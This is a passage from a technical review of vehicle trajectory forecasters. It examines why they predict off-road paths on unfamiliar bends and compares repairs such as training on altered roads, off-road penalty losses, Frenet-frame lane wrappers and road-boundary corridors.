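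Training a forecaster in one city and testing it in another from the same dataset keeps the recording equipment the same. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* does this with Boston and Singapore, in both directions, and reports that forecasts get worse in the unfamiliar city. But people drive on the left in Singapore, so the two cities differ in traffic rules as well as street plans.

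Splitting one dataset in a controlled way can isolate a single difference between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. Navarro and colleagues report that AutoBot's distance errors changed by about 1% between the two on a uniform split, but rose by 18 to 37% on two splits with a deliberate difference.

Overfitting to common layouts is therefore plausible but only partly demonstrated. The scene attack provides the strongest evidence because it changes only the road's shape and, in some scenes, the vehicle's speed. The studies of new datasets and cities show that forecasters lose accuracy on data they weren't trained on, but not how much of the loss comes from the roads. A more direct test would remove sharply curved roads from one dataset's training split, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the change in accuracy on curved roads in the test split.

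### Forecasts without a map

Map-ablation studies train a forecaster with and without the map and compare the errors. *Frozen LLMs as Map-Aware Spatio-Temporal Reasoners for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2026) did this with forecasters built around language models. Adding the map did not significantly reduce the ADE over 2 s, and with LLaMA2 it increased the error by 4.9%. Over longer horizons, the map reduced both ADE and FDE.

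Geometry can explain why a forecaster makes little use of the map. The error of a straight-line forecast on a bend grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a network trained and scored on short forecasts gains less accuracy from using the map.

Map detail may matter less than expected. *SD-RouteFusion* cites a study in which a leading forecaster lost no significant accuracy when an ordinary navigation map replaced the HD map. Benchmark accuracy may therefore depend mainly on the general course of the road, which a forecaster could learn without tracing each lane exactly.

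None of these results shows that a forecaster will follow an unfamiliar bend. Bahari and colleagues make the same point about earlier ablations of LaneGCN, which measured accuracy on ordinary roads.

### A diagnostic procedure

The procedure below combines the published tests with controls they lacked. It needs recorded scenes with moving cars, and each scene with a bent road needs a control with a straight road and the same slowed history. Otherwise a change in the forecast could come from the lower speed rather than the bend.

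1. Hide the history. Run the forecaster with the full history, with only the latest step, and with none. Repeat the last test with the scene rotated at random, so that the axes don't reveal the vehicle's direction.
2. Remove the map. Compare the forecasts on ordinary roads and on bends, with separate scores for vehicles that are about to start turning.
3. Swap the map. Keep the vehicle's history and replace the straight map with a bent one, then with the map from another scene. Here the tester measures only whether the forecast changes, since the correct forecast depends on whether the new map is true.
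4. Vary the sharpness. Increase the strength of the bend in small steps, to the left and to the right, and record how far the forecast moves with the lane.

Removing an input from a trained network can cause errors simply because the network was never trained without it. For the first two steps, the tester should therefore also retrain the forecaster without the removed input.

The fourth step needs a measure other than the off-road rate. Let $y_{\text{bent}}(x)$ and $y_{\text{straight}}(x)$ be the sideways positions of the forecast at distance $x$ ahead on the two roads, and let $f(x-b)$ be the sideways shift of the lane. The forecast's response to the bend is

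$$r(x) = \frac{y_{\text{bent}}(x)-y_{\text{straight}}(x)}{f(x-b)}.$$

A forecast that ignores the bend has $r=0$, and one that follows it has $r=1$. If the lane moves 8 m to the left and the forecast moves 2 m, $r=0.25$. Forecasts with $r=0$ and $r=0.25$ would probably both be off-road, but only the one with $r=0.25$ shows any use of the map.

| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| The forecast follows the bend only when the history is hidden | Past motion was overriding the map |
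| The forecast hardly changes when the map is removed or swapped | The network makes little use of the map |
| $r$ is near 1 on gentle bends and falls on sharp ones | The network reads the map, but not reliably for bends sharper than those in training |
| $r$ is near 0 even on gentle bends | A shortage of sharp bends is not the main cause |
| $r$ is the same on left and right, but HOR differs | The oncoming lane is hiding some failures on one side |

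If the response falls only on sharp bends, the tester still has to separate the effect of having too few examples from the effect of the output format. This requires training four versions of the forecaster, with x-y or lane-based output and with or without sharp bends in the training data. If adding the bends helps the x-y version much more than the lane-based one, the two causes are acting together, as the results in the Frenet frame suggest. Training each version several times would show whether the difference is larger than the normal variation between runs.

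## Repairing a forecaster by training on altered roads and penalising off-road output

If forecasters leave the road partly because their training data contains too few sharp bends, adding such bends should help. Bahari and colleagues tried this with LaneGCN. They fine-tuned the network by training it for 10 more epochs (passes through the data) on the original recordings combined with altered scenes from the scene attack. They then compared the fine-tuned network with the original on bends of increasing strength.

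| Strength | HOR before | HOR after | SOR before | SOR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 35% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| 5 | 49% | 30% | 19% | 10% |
| 7 | 58% | 38% | 22% | 13% |
| 9 | 66% | 46% | 23% | 14% |

The paper's abstract reports a 30–40% reduction in the off-road rate, which is a relative figure. At full strength, HOR fell by 20 percentage points from 66%, a 30% reduction, and SOR fell by 9 points from 23%, a 39% reduction. The repaired network still predicts a path off the road in almost half of the scenes.

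Measured in percentage points, the gains are higher in extreme cases, as Bahari and colleagues say. As a share of the original failures, the largest fall in HOR was 40%, at strength 3. The repaired network fails on bends of strength 9 about as often as the original failed at strength 5. Its failures are also almost as severe as before, with an average of 30% of points off-road in the failed scenes, compared with 35% before the repair (calculated by dividing SOR by HOR).

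The repair did not measurably worsen accuracy on ordinary roads. The original and repaired forecasters both had an average displacement error of 1.35 m and a final error of 2.98 m on the original scenes. Displacement errors are not available for the altered roads, so part of the fall in the off-road rate could come from the repaired forecaster predicting that cars brake before the bend. In one published example, the original forecaster continues the car's past motion while the repaired one follows the road, so the repaired forecaster did learn to use the map in at least some scenes.

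Hallgarten and colleagues, however, write that training on altered roads relieves the problem only slightly. They didn't train a forecaster this way themselves, but were interpreting the same results. "Slightly" seems too harsh for a 20-point fall after ten epochs, though 46% is still far too high to call the forecaster repaired. They also reject rebalancing the training data so that difficult scenes appear more often, because it would mean discarding most of the straight driving and labelling a lot of new data. That objection doesn't apply to bending recorded roads, which needs no new labels.

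### The same bends in training and testing

The more serious problem is that the altered roads in the training and test data come from the same three functions, and all begin to bend 5 m ahead of the car. The network may have learned to recognise those shapes at that distance without getting better at following other roads.

Training on two of the functions and testing on the third would be a weaker test of generalisation than it seems. The double turn consists of two smooth turns, and the ripple road looks much like an S-bend over a 3 s forecast, so a network trained on any two of the functions has already been trained on something close to the third.

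Bahari and colleagues also don't say whether they searched for the worst bends again after fine-tuning or reused the ones that had made the original network fail. Their transfer test shows that this could make a large difference. Their search against WIMP found failures in 63% of scenes, and LaneGCN failed on 63% of those saved roads, which is about 40% of all scenes. A search aimed at LaneGCN itself found failures in 66% of scenes. Reusing roads found for another forecaster could therefore lower the measured failure rate by up to 26 points without any repair. The effect would probably be smaller here, since a fine-tuned LaneGCN resembles the original much more than it resembles WIMP.

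### A fairer test of a repair

A sound test needs roads that differ from the training roads, a search that targets the repaired forecaster, and a check on ordinary driving. It could run as follows:

1. Split the recordings by place before altering any of them, so that no test scene is a bent version of a street in the training data.
2. Test on bend shapes, strengths and starting distances that the training data did not include.
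3. Run a new search against each forecaster with the same number of attempts. Also test every forecaster on one fixed set of random bends, which favours none of them.
4. Test on recordings of real sharp bends and roundabouts, preferably from another dataset.
5. Measure displacement error and off-road rate on ordinary roads, with separate results for cars that go straight. A forecaster that has seen too many bends might start predicting turns on straight roads.
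6. Compare the repaired forecaster with a copy fine-tuned for just as long on the original data alone, and repeat both from several random seeds.

For the second step, a circular arc would make a simple new shape. If $u$ is the distance past the start of the bend and $R$ is the radius, the sideways shift is

$$f_{\text{arc}}(u) = R - \sqrt{R^2-u^2}, \qquad 0 \le u \le \ell,$$

after which the road continues straight in its new direction. With $R = 15$ m and $\ell = 8$ m, the road shifts by 2.3 m and reaches a slope of 0.63, close to the 2 m and 0.6 of the illustrated smooth turn. But the arc is at its tightest from the first metre, whereas the smooth turn tightens gradually. A network that had learned to follow roads should handle both about equally well.

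A forecaster trained to follow real bends may also follow false ones more readily, so a further check should use a tampered map. Neither the fine-tuning study nor Hallgarten and colleagues tested for this.

To test forecasters on another dataset, Yao and colleagues first made Argoverse 2 and Waymo comparable. They matched the history lengths, set both forecasts to 4.1 s, and removed the lane boundaries and the labels for lanes in junctions, which Waymo doesn't provide consistently. They then tested a different kind of data augmentation, in which forecasters also learn from the futures of the other vehicles in each scene.

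Their results show how easily a percentage can mislead. The table gives minADE for forecasters trained on Waymo. Yao and colleagues don't print some of these errors, so the missing ones are calculated from the differences they published. EP-Q is their small polynomial forecaster.

| Forecaster | Other vehicles in training | Error on Waymo | Error on Argoverse 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | No | 0.395 m | 0.744 m | 88% |
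| QCNet | Yes | 0.344 m | 0.695 m | 102% |
| EP-Q | No | 0.370 m | 0.680 m | 84% |
| EP-Q | Yes | 0.359 m | 0.611 m | 70% |

The augmentation reduced QCNet's error on the unfamiliar dataset by 5 cm. It reduced the error on familiar data by a larger proportion, so the percentage increase in error from familiar to unfamiliar data rose from 88 to 102%. Yao and colleagues conclude from this rise that the augmentation made QCNet less robust, but a repair should be judged by the error on unfamiliar roads before and after it.

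### Penalties for bad predictions

Fine-tuning on altered roads requires a target trajectory for each road. The pseudo-ground truth can serve as the target if the tester corrects its timing. Otherwise, the forecaster would learn that cars accelerate through sharp bends. Penalising off-road predictions avoids this problem because the penalty requires only the map.

Rahimi and Alahi add penalties of this kind to the ordinary training loss:

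$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts. These penalties apply to all $K$ modes, whereas the usual distance penalty corrects only the mode nearest the recorded path.

The off-road loss is the off-road score $D$ defined earlier, including its safety margin. The software counts a predicted point as on the road if a ray drawn from it crosses the edges of the drivable area an odd number of times. During training, the gradient of this loss moves each off-road point straight towards the nearest part of the road.

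The direction loss penalises paths that run against the traffic. If $p$ is a point on a lane centreline with heading $\theta_p$, and the predicted car at $z_t^k$ has heading $\gamma_t^k$, the mismatch between them is

$$\delta(p, z_t^k) = \max\big(\lVert p-z_t^k\rVert-m_d,\,0\big)+\max\big(|\theta_p-\gamma_t^k|-m_\theta,\,0\big),$$

where $m_d$ and $m_\theta$ are the distance and angle that go unpenalised. The loss uses the best match among all the centreline points:

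$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dir}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_p \delta(p, z_t^k).$$

Suppose a forecaster predicts that a car will drive the wrong way down the oncoming lane. The centreline beneath the car points the opposite way, a mismatch of 3.14 radians. The centreline of its proper lane has the right heading but is 3.5 m away, a mismatch of 3.5. The smaller mismatch counts, so the penalty for each such point is about 3.1 before the margins are applied. Searching all the centrelines matters at junctions, where the nearest one may lead somewhere the car isn't going.

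The third penalty discourages the modes from bunching together. It starts from the total distance between every pair of modes that stay on the road:

$$V = \sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\ \text{on-road}}}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert z_t^i-z_t^j\rVert.$$

A larger $V$ means more varied predictions, so $V$ must have a minus sign in the total loss. Off-road modes don't count toward $V$, so the forecaster can't increase it by predicting varied paths that leave the road.

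### Results of the penalties on altered roads

Rahimi and Alahi trained Autobots and Wayformer with these losses on ordinary recordings, then measured the off-road score, where lower is better, under the scene attack.

| Forecaster | Dataset | No penalty | Off-road loss only | All three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobots | nuScenes | 4.69 | 3.34 | 3.09 |
| Autobots | Argoverse 2 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 0.80 |
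| Wayformer | nuScenes | 8.89 | 7.41 | 6.93 |
| Wayformer | Argoverse 2 | 4.16 | 1.69 | 3.53 |

All eight repaired versions did better than the originals. The average reduction of 37% given in the abstract matches these scores only if it is calculated from the better repair in each row. The average reduction is 30% for the off-road loss alone and 26% for all three losses together.

The largest fall is Wayformer's 59% on Argoverse 2, but its score on the original roads fell by the same proportion, from 0.68 to 0.28. Its score on altered roads was still about six times as bad as on the original ones. On nuScenes, the off-road loss lowered Wayformer's score by 42% on original roads but only 17% on altered ones. The benefit therefore carries over to unfamiliar bends, but not always in full, as expected, since the penalty applied only to roads in the training data.

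These scores may overstate how well the repair works, since the forecasters were trained on the same quantity that the test measures. Because the score includes the margin, a forecaster could improve its score by keeping its paths further from the edge, without reducing the number of paths that leave the road. Rahimi and Alahi don't report HOR or ORP, either of which would show whether fewer paths leave the road.

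The penalties had mixed effects on ordinary accuracy. On Argoverse 2, the off-road loss alone lowered Autobots' minFDE from 1.86 to 1.68 m. Using all three losses together raised it to 1.99 m, even though that version had the best off-road score.

### Why more penalties can undo a gain

For Wayformer on Argoverse 2, the version with all three losses scored 3.53 on altered roads, more than twice the 1.69 with the off-road loss alone. The most likely reason is the training schedule. Rahimi and Alahi trained the off-road version from scratch, but introducing the diversity loss at the start made training unstable, so they fine-tuned the original forecaster for 10 epochs to produce the version with all three losses. They acknowledge that this may have limited its improvement.

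The losses can also pull in opposite directions. Take six on-road modes of 60 points each, with one path near the right edge of the road and the other five to its left. Moving one point of that path 1 m further right, directly away from the others, raises $V$ by $5/60 = 1/12$. If the point is inside the margin, the same move raises the off-road loss by $1/6$. With weights $\beta$ for diversity and $\alpha$ for the off-road loss, the two penalties together favour moving towards the edge when

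$$\frac{\beta}{12} > \frac{\alpha}{6}, \qquad \text{or}\quad \beta > 2\alpha.$$

This calculation leaves out the accuracy and direction losses. Once any point of the path crosses the edge, the whole path drops out of $V$ and gets no reward for going further. Too much weight on the diversity loss would therefore tend to leave paths close to the edge, where a small error on an unfamiliar bend puts them off the road.

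The published results don't show how much this conflict contributed. The diversity loss alone barely changed Wayformer's off-road score on the original Argoverse 2 roads (0.69 against 0.68). In the other three rows of the table, all three losses together gave better results than the off-road loss alone. Fine-tuning the original Wayformer for 10 epochs with only the off-road loss would separate the two explanations. If its score on altered roads also stayed near 3.5, the schedule would be the cause.

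A more promising experiment would apply the off-road loss to altered roads during training. Forecasters seldom leave the road on ordinary recordings, so the loss is often close to zero there, but it would have much more effect on sharp bends. Bahari and colleagues trained on altered roads without this loss, and Rahimi and Alahi used the loss without altered roads. Training would still have to penalise inaccurate forecasts, or the forecaster could avoid the off-road loss by predicting that every car stands still.

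### Recent variants of the off-road loss

*SV-WAM* (2026) uses an off-road penalty in a network that plans a self-driving car's own path from its cameras. It applies the penalty to the car's whole outline instead of its centre. A simulated controller first follows the planned path, so the penalty applies to the motion the car would actually make. *SV-WAM* combines the penalties for the parts of the outline in a smooth average that weights the largest ones most heavily. The same approach could work for forecasts of other vehicles if the forecaster knew their size.

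*Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (2026) uses the map only in the training loss. The forecaster is a basic recurrent network that does not take the map as input, which keeps it simple and fast. It could learn where the lanes run at a junction it has trained on, but an off-road loss could not teach it to respond to a new bend in the map, because changing the map would not change its input.

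### Pre-training on bent and synthetic maps

A forecaster can also be trained on altered roads before it is trained on real data. In *Pre-training on Synthetic Driving Data for Trajectory Prediction*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) generated 370,000 scenes from the Argoverse 1 maps, 165,000 of them on maps bent with versions of the smooth and double turns. They trained the forecaster DenseTNT on these scenes, then fine-tuned it on real recordings.

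Their synthetic cars slow down for bends, which makes the paths more realistic than recordings bent to fit the road. A planner searches over accelerations and picks the path with the lowest total cost, where each step costs

$$5a^2 + 5\kappa v^2 + (v-v_d)^2.$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration, $\kappa$ the curvature of the road, $v$ the speed and $v_d$ the speed the car would choose on a straight road. The illustrated smooth turn has a maximum curvature of 0.079 per metre. At that curvature, a car with a $v_d$ of 10 m/s has the lowest cost at about 7.2 m/s, ignoring the cost of braking. The bends are harder to assess because the published exponent of 20 may be a misprint. It would give them a radius of under 1.5 m, which no ordinary car could follow.

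The researchers pre-train the network on a task other than forecasting. In one version, they hide half of the lanes and train it to reconstruct them from the rest. In another, they hide the car's path. The table gives the results on ordinary Argoverse 1 scenes.

| Use of synthetic scenes | Miss rate | minFDE | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.73% | 1.067 m | 0.805 m |
| Lane reconstruction, original maps | 9.40% | 1.052 m | 0.769 m |
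| Lane reconstruction, original and bent maps | 9.20% | 1.034 m | 0.757 m |
| Path reconstruction, original and bent maps | 9.24% | 1.026 m | 0.738 m |
| Added directly to the training data | 9.45% | 1.057 m | 0.743 m |

Adding the bent maps lowered minFDE by less than 2 cm. Some of that improvement may come from having more scenes, since the full set is 80% larger than the part on original maps. Pre-training on the synthetic scenes gave a lower miss rate than adding them directly to the training data, perhaps because the final training then used only real driving.

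Li and colleagues didn't measure off-road predictions or run the scene attack, so it is unknown whether pre-training on bent maps keeps a forecaster on an unfamiliar road. Their accuracy gains don't show that it does, because a forecaster can benefit from pre-training without learning anything more about roads. In *PPT* (2024), which pre-trains forecasters on automatically labelled trajectories, leaving the map empty during pre-training worked about as well as including it.

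*Multiple Future Prediction Leveraging Synthetic Trajectories* (2020) creates training data by generating a random path first and then drawing the road and pavements around it, which could supply bends of almost any shape. *PreTraM* (2022) trains a network to connect trajectories with the maps around them, and reports final errors up to 6.9% lower than those of popular forecasters. According to the survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a method from 2022 generates synthetic paths at made-up speeds along the lanes of real maps. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of motion prediction that paths made by such rules lack the complex manoeuvres and close interactions of real traffic.

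That shortcoming matters less for teaching a forecaster to follow a bend than for teaching it how drivers behave at a busy junction. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a forecaster on altered maps and then tested it on kinds of bend absent from the training data.

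## Repairing a forecaster by tying its output to the road

After fine-tuning on altered roads, LaneGCN still predicted an off-road path in 46% of scenes. Another repair leaves the training recordings unchanged and changes the form of the forecaster's output, so that the network most easily produces a path that follows the road. Hallgarten and colleagues did this by predicting in a Frenet frame, and Abouelazm and colleagues by building each path between the two edges of the road. On the added bends, off-road rates fell to between 1 and 4%.

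### Converting a point to lane coordinates

A Frenet frame describes a position by two numbers: $s$, the distance along a lane centreline, and $d$, the offset to the left of it. To convert a point $p$, find the closest point $q$ on the centreline. Then

$$s = \text{length of the centreline up to } q, \qquad d = (p-q)\cdot n,$$

where $n$ is a vector of length 1 that points left, at right angles to the lane.

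Take the illustrated smooth turn again, with the car at the origin. The centreline is straight for 5 m, curves for 10.3 m and reaches the point (15, 2). From there it runs straight in the direction (0.857, 0.514). Suppose a predicted point is at (24, 8.5), which is 9 m forward and 6.5 m to the left of the end of the curve. Its lane coordinates are

$$s = 5 + 10.3 + (9\times 0.857 + 6.5\times 0.514) \approx 26.4\ \text{m},$$
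$$d = -9\times 0.514 + 6.5\times 0.857 \approx 0.9\ \text{m}.$$

To convert back, go 26.4 m along the centreline and step 0.9 m to the left.

A car at 9 m/s that ignored the bend would be at (27, 0) after 3 s. In lane coordinates, this point is $s = 24.6$ m and $d = -7.9$ m. A network that predicts in these coordinates would have to output an offset of almost 8 m to send the car straight off the road.

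The conversion can fail far inside a tight bend, where a point may be equally close to two parts of the centreline. This seldom matters on the illustrated turn, whose tightest radius is 12.7 m. On the double turn at full strength, the tightest radius is 5.6 m, and a car two lanes over on the inside may have no unique position.

### Running the forecaster once per lane

Hallgarten and colleagues built a wrapper, meaning software that converts a forecaster's inputs and outputs but leaves the network's design unchanged. It works as follows:

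1. Find the closest lane whose direction is within 45° of the vehicle's heading. Follow its centreline until it is 110 m long, and make a separate copy for each branch at a fork or junction.
2. For each of the $N$ resulting centrelines, convert the whole scene into that centreline's frame, with the vehicle at $s=0$. Speeds stay the same. For lane points, curvature replaces the heading, so the network still receives the sharpness of the bend.
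3. Run the forecaster in each frame. With six modes per run, this gives $6N$ paths.
4. Convert the paths back to x and y.
5. Select six of them.

For the last step, a small separate network gives each centreline $C$ a probability, based on the vehicle's past motion and the shape of the centreline. The probability of a path $z$ is then

$$p(z) = p(C)\,p(z \mid C).$$

The wrapper takes the most probable path, discards all others that end within 1.0 m of it, and repeats until it has six.

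In training, the wrapper uses only the centreline closest to the vehicle's recorded future path. The network therefore learns from examples in which the driver roughly followed the reference lane, which strengthens its tendency to predict paths that follow that lane.

The network that scores the lanes still uses x and y coordinates, so an unfamiliar bend could cause it to score the wrong branch of a fork higher, although the predicted path would be on the road.

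### Fewer off-road paths, but many missed end points

The table gives the results for LaneGCN. As before, a miss means the most probable path ends more than 2 m from the true end point or the pseudo-ground truth.

| Road | ORP | ORP, wrapped | minADE | minADE, wrapped | Miss rate | Miss rate, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.645 m | 0.737 m | 48.7% | 54.1% |
| Smooth turn | 38.2% | 3.1% | 2.063 m | 1.209 m | 93.9% | 85.6% |
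| Double turn | 63.9% | 3.5% | 2.372 m | 0.987 m | 94.4% | 70.3% |
| Ripple road | 61.2% | 2.9% | 3.094 m | 1.144 m | 96.2% | 81.7% |

The wrapper cut the off-road probability by over 90% on all three bends. MultiPath++ improved just as much, with its off-road probability falling to 3.5–3.7%.

The wrapped LaneGCN does far less well on miss rate. Its most probable end point was still more than 2 m off in 70 to 86% of altered scenes. Since nearly all its paths stay on the road, many of these errors probably place the car on the right road but too far ahead or too far back. The distorted timing of the pseudo-ground truth may account for some of them, but a planner deciding whether to pull out in front of a car needs that car's position as well as its route.

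The wrapped LaneGCN does more than follow the lane. The constant-acceleration rule in the same frame has an even lower ORP, but its minADE on the altered roads is about 2.2 m, roughly twice that of the wrapped LaneGCN.

On ordinary roads, the wrapper raised LaneGCN's minADE by 14% and MultiPath++'s by 8%, from 0.772 to 0.837 m. The paper's abstract says the gain comes "without sacrificing average performance", but its limitations section reports a slight loss.

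Hallgarten and colleagues suggest that better lane scores would improve the predictions, but their own results limit how much this could help. When they gave the wrapper the lane that the driver actually took, LaneGCN's minADE fell only from 0.737 to 0.716 m, so choosing among lanes explains about a quarter of the loss in accuracy. The rest may come from the conversion. For example, if the mapped centreline wavers slightly, a smooth drive measured from it has waves, which the network then has to predict.

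### Lane paths without the Frenet frame

The wrapper assigns each forecast to a lane and changes its coordinates. *PBP* (Afshar, Deo and colleagues, 2023) tested these two changes separately. It kept HiVT's map and motion encoder and replaced the part that produces trajectories. The new method considers about 600 candidate lane paths per vehicle, including some that start in neighbouring lanes, and predicts a trajectory for each one it selects. All scores below are for ordinary Argoverse 1 roads.

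| How the network produces a path | Predicted points off-road | minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, in x and y (HiVT) | 6.9% | 0.996 m |
| Choose an end point on the map, then predict in x and y | 0.8% | 1.095 m |
| Choose a whole lane path, then predict in x and y | 0.5% | 1.048 m |
| Choose a whole lane path, then predict in a Frenet frame | 0.4% | 1.008 m |

Almost all the reduction comes from choosing a place on the map first. The Frenet frame adds little to road-following here, though it recovers most of the lost accuracy. The frame might matter more on sharp, unfamiliar bends, but Afshar and colleagues did not run the scene attack.

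The size of their improvement is also uncertain. The share of off-road points fell by 94% in the controlled test, but the share of off-road trajectories was only 38% lower on the public Argoverse leaderboard, where 99.30% of their trajectories stayed in the drivable area, compared with 98.88% for a larger version of HiVT. The two baselines also behave differently. If 6.9% of HiVT's points were off-road in the controlled test, at least 6.9% of its trajectories were too, compared with 1.12% for the larger version on the leaderboard.

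In *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2020) tested a forecaster on real unfamiliar roads. Their forecaster, GoalNet, uses lane coordinates for both its inputs and its lane-following predictions. They trained it in one American city and tested it in another with more unusual road layouts. The ADE of its most probable path rose by 1%, from 2.59 to 2.62 m, while the errors of two forecasters that predict in x and y rose by 9%, to 2.89 m, and by 15%, to 3.3 m. Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, also report that adding a Frenet conversion to existing forecasters noticeably improved their forecasts in unfamiliar settings.

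Giving a forecaster a reference lane does not seem to be enough to keep its predictions on the road. Afshar and colleagues list WIMP among the models that predict relative to a lane path, yet its predictions left the road in 63% of scenes in the original scene attack. WIMP uses a simple rule to pick the closest lane path and does not learn to choose among several.

### Building a path between the edges of the road

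Abouelazm and colleagues replace single lanes with corridors in their model. A corridor covers all the lanes that lead in one direction, such as straight on or right, and has a left and a right boundary. They use corridors to avoid a separate run for each lane, which is slow and makes lane changes awkward to represent.

The software treats the map as a graph of connected lanes. From the vehicle's position and heading, it finds the lanes the vehicle could be in and the lanes it could reach. It groups the reachable lanes by direction and picks the leftmost and rightmost in each group. To trace the left boundary, it searches for a route to the leftmost lane and moves to a lane further left whenever it can. It traces the right boundary the same way, but moves right instead. The software then smooths both boundaries, places a point every metre for up to 150 m, and keeps at most six corridors.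 A typical Argoverse 2 scene has three or four.

For each mode, the network predicts a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for every pair of boundary points. If $\ell_i$ and $r_i$ are the left and right points, the path goes through

$$q_i = w_i\,\ell_i + (1-w_i)\,r_i.$$

The path runs down the middle of the corridor when $w_i = 0.5$, and a gradual increase in $w_i$ from 0.3 to 0.7 moves it left, as in a lane change.

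The network also predicts an acceleration for each time step, limited to 8 m/s² either way, which determines how fast the vehicle moves. A pure-pursuit layer then steers the vehicle along the path. At each step, it picks a goal point on the path $L = 10$ m ahead and measures how far the goal is to one side of the vehicle. If that distance is $e_t$, the curvature and the new heading are

$$\kappa_t = \mathrm{sgn}(e_t)\,\min\!\left(\frac{2|e_t|}{L^2},\ 0.3\right), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t.$$

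For a goal 2 m to the left, $\kappa_t$ is 0.04 per metre, which corresponds to a turning radius of 25 m. At 9 m/s, the vehicle turns about 2° in a tenth of a second.

### Why the weighted path stays on the road

Each point $q_i$ lies on the straight line between the left and right edges of the road, so if the ground between them is drivable, the point is on the road whatever the weight. When a tester adds a bend, the edges bend with it, and so does every path the network can produce. Even an untrained network would produce points between the edges. A low off-road rate is therefore evidence that the construction works, but very weak evidence that the network has learned anything about bends.

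The guarantee isn't complete. Smoothing can push a boundary slightly off the true edge, and Abouelazm and colleagues attribute their few remaining off-road points to this. The steering layer can also leave the path because it steers toward a point 10 m ahead, so it starts to turn before the bend and cuts the corner. A small-angle calculation puts the cut at roughly 0.7 m for the illustrated smooth turn. That is harmless for a path in the middle of a 3 m lane but not for one along the inner edge.

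The search for boundaries also failed in 0.28% of Argoverse 2 scenarios, about 700 of the 250,000, because the map had gaps in the drivable area or lacked some lanes.

### The boundary model's results

On the 100 altered scenes, the hard off-road rate (HOR) fell from 66% for HPTR, the unmodified network, to 1.0% for the modified one, and the share of off-road points fell from 26% to 0.3%. The improvement is far too large to be due to chance. If HOR counts all six paths per scene, 1.0% is six paths, and all six could come from one scene. With only 100 scenes tested, the true share of scenes with a failure could then still be about 5%.

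The boundary model also eliminated physically infeasible motion, as judged by limits on acceleration and curvature, because its design enforces both limits. HPTR broke one of them in 15.6% of its predicted steps, and 89.1% of its trajectories had at least one such step. Even the recorded traffic broke them in 10.0% of steps, mainly because of noise in the data. The boundary model's layer, as described, has no joint limit on acceleration, curvature and speed. For example, if the goal point is 5 m to one side, the curvature is 0.1 per metre, and a car at 10 m/s would need about 1 $g$ of sideways grip to follow it, which is more than the 0.7 $g$ allowed in the scene attack.

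The accuracy loss on ordinary Argoverse 2 roads was small. The middle row shows a version of HPTR with motion limits but no boundaries.

| Forecaster | minADE | minFDE | Final error, most probable path | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPTR | 0.88 m | 1.71 m | 5.60 m | 26% |
| HPTR with motion limits | 1.10 m | 2.01 m | 6.12 m | 31% |
| Boundary model | 0.95 m | 1.82 m | 5.51 m | 30% |

The motion limits reduce accuracy, and the boundaries recover most of the loss. Some loss is unavoidable when the recorded paths break the limits. A simulated vehicle that followed the recorded paths as closely as the limits allowed still had an average error of 0.21 m.

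### Lane-aligned candidates in a traffic generator

*Path Diffuser* ties its output to the road more loosely. Before denoising, it generates candidate paths along nearby lanes in a Frenet frame, using a range of speeds and sideways offsets. Its diffusion model takes these candidates as input, and in the tests on altered maps, each denoising step also nudges the path towards the nearest candidate.

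On altered maps, the candidates follow the new bends, but their measured advantage over the version without them, which often drew nearly straight paths, is smaller than the published pictures suggest:

| Version | Off-road, altered maps | Final distance from lane centre, original maps | Same, altered maps | FDE, altered maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without candidates | 5.52% | 1.25 m | 1.90 m | 8.14 m |
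| With candidates | 5.40% | 1.37 m | 1.52 m | 8.63 m |

Both off-road rates are close to that of recorded traffic, so the distance from the lane is more informative. Altering the map increased this distance by 0.65 m without candidates but only 0.15 m with them. But the candidates made the paths less like the recorded ones on both altered and unaltered maps. This matters less for a simulator meant to produce varied traffic than for a forecaster.

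### Missed branches and vehicles that leave their lanes

A forecaster tied to lanes depends on finding the right ones. The wrapper starts its search from a single lane, so it may find only one branch when a vehicle has just passed the point where a lane divides. Hallgarten and colleagues trace most of the remaining off-road predictions to such cases. The network partly compensates by predicting a path far from its reference lane, along the missing branch, but some points end up slightly off the road. Starting from several nearby lanes, as PBP and the boundary model do, should make missed branches less common.

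The network can compensate because a Frenet frame allows any value of $d$. The wrapper only makes lane-following easier to predict, and Hallgarten and colleagues show lane changes and illegal manoeuvres among the network's predictions. The boundary model can only predict positions inside its corridor. If a car turns into an unmapped driveway and stops 4 m beyond the right-hand boundary, every prediction will be wrong by about 4 m or more. A car that overtakes in the oncoming lane also leaves the corridor, which covers only permitted directions of travel. The model can't give such a manoeuvre even a small probability, so the planner receives no warning of it.

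Some forecasters add paths that aren't tied to a lane. GoalNet always has at least one, which in practice tends to continue the vehicle's current motion. In two published examples, this path gets a probability of 2% for a car following its lane and 27% for a car passing another vehicle. PBP trains a second, lane-free output for vehicles that stray more than 5 m from every candidate lane path, and a classifier chooses between the two outputs.

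Adding free paths to lane-based ones can even improve ordinary accuracy. PiH, the forecaster in Li, Zhang and colleagues' *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023), combines 16 lane-based paths with 64 typical path shapes taken from the training data. Its minADE on Argoverse 1 was 0.73 m with the lane-based paths alone and 0.70 m with both kinds.

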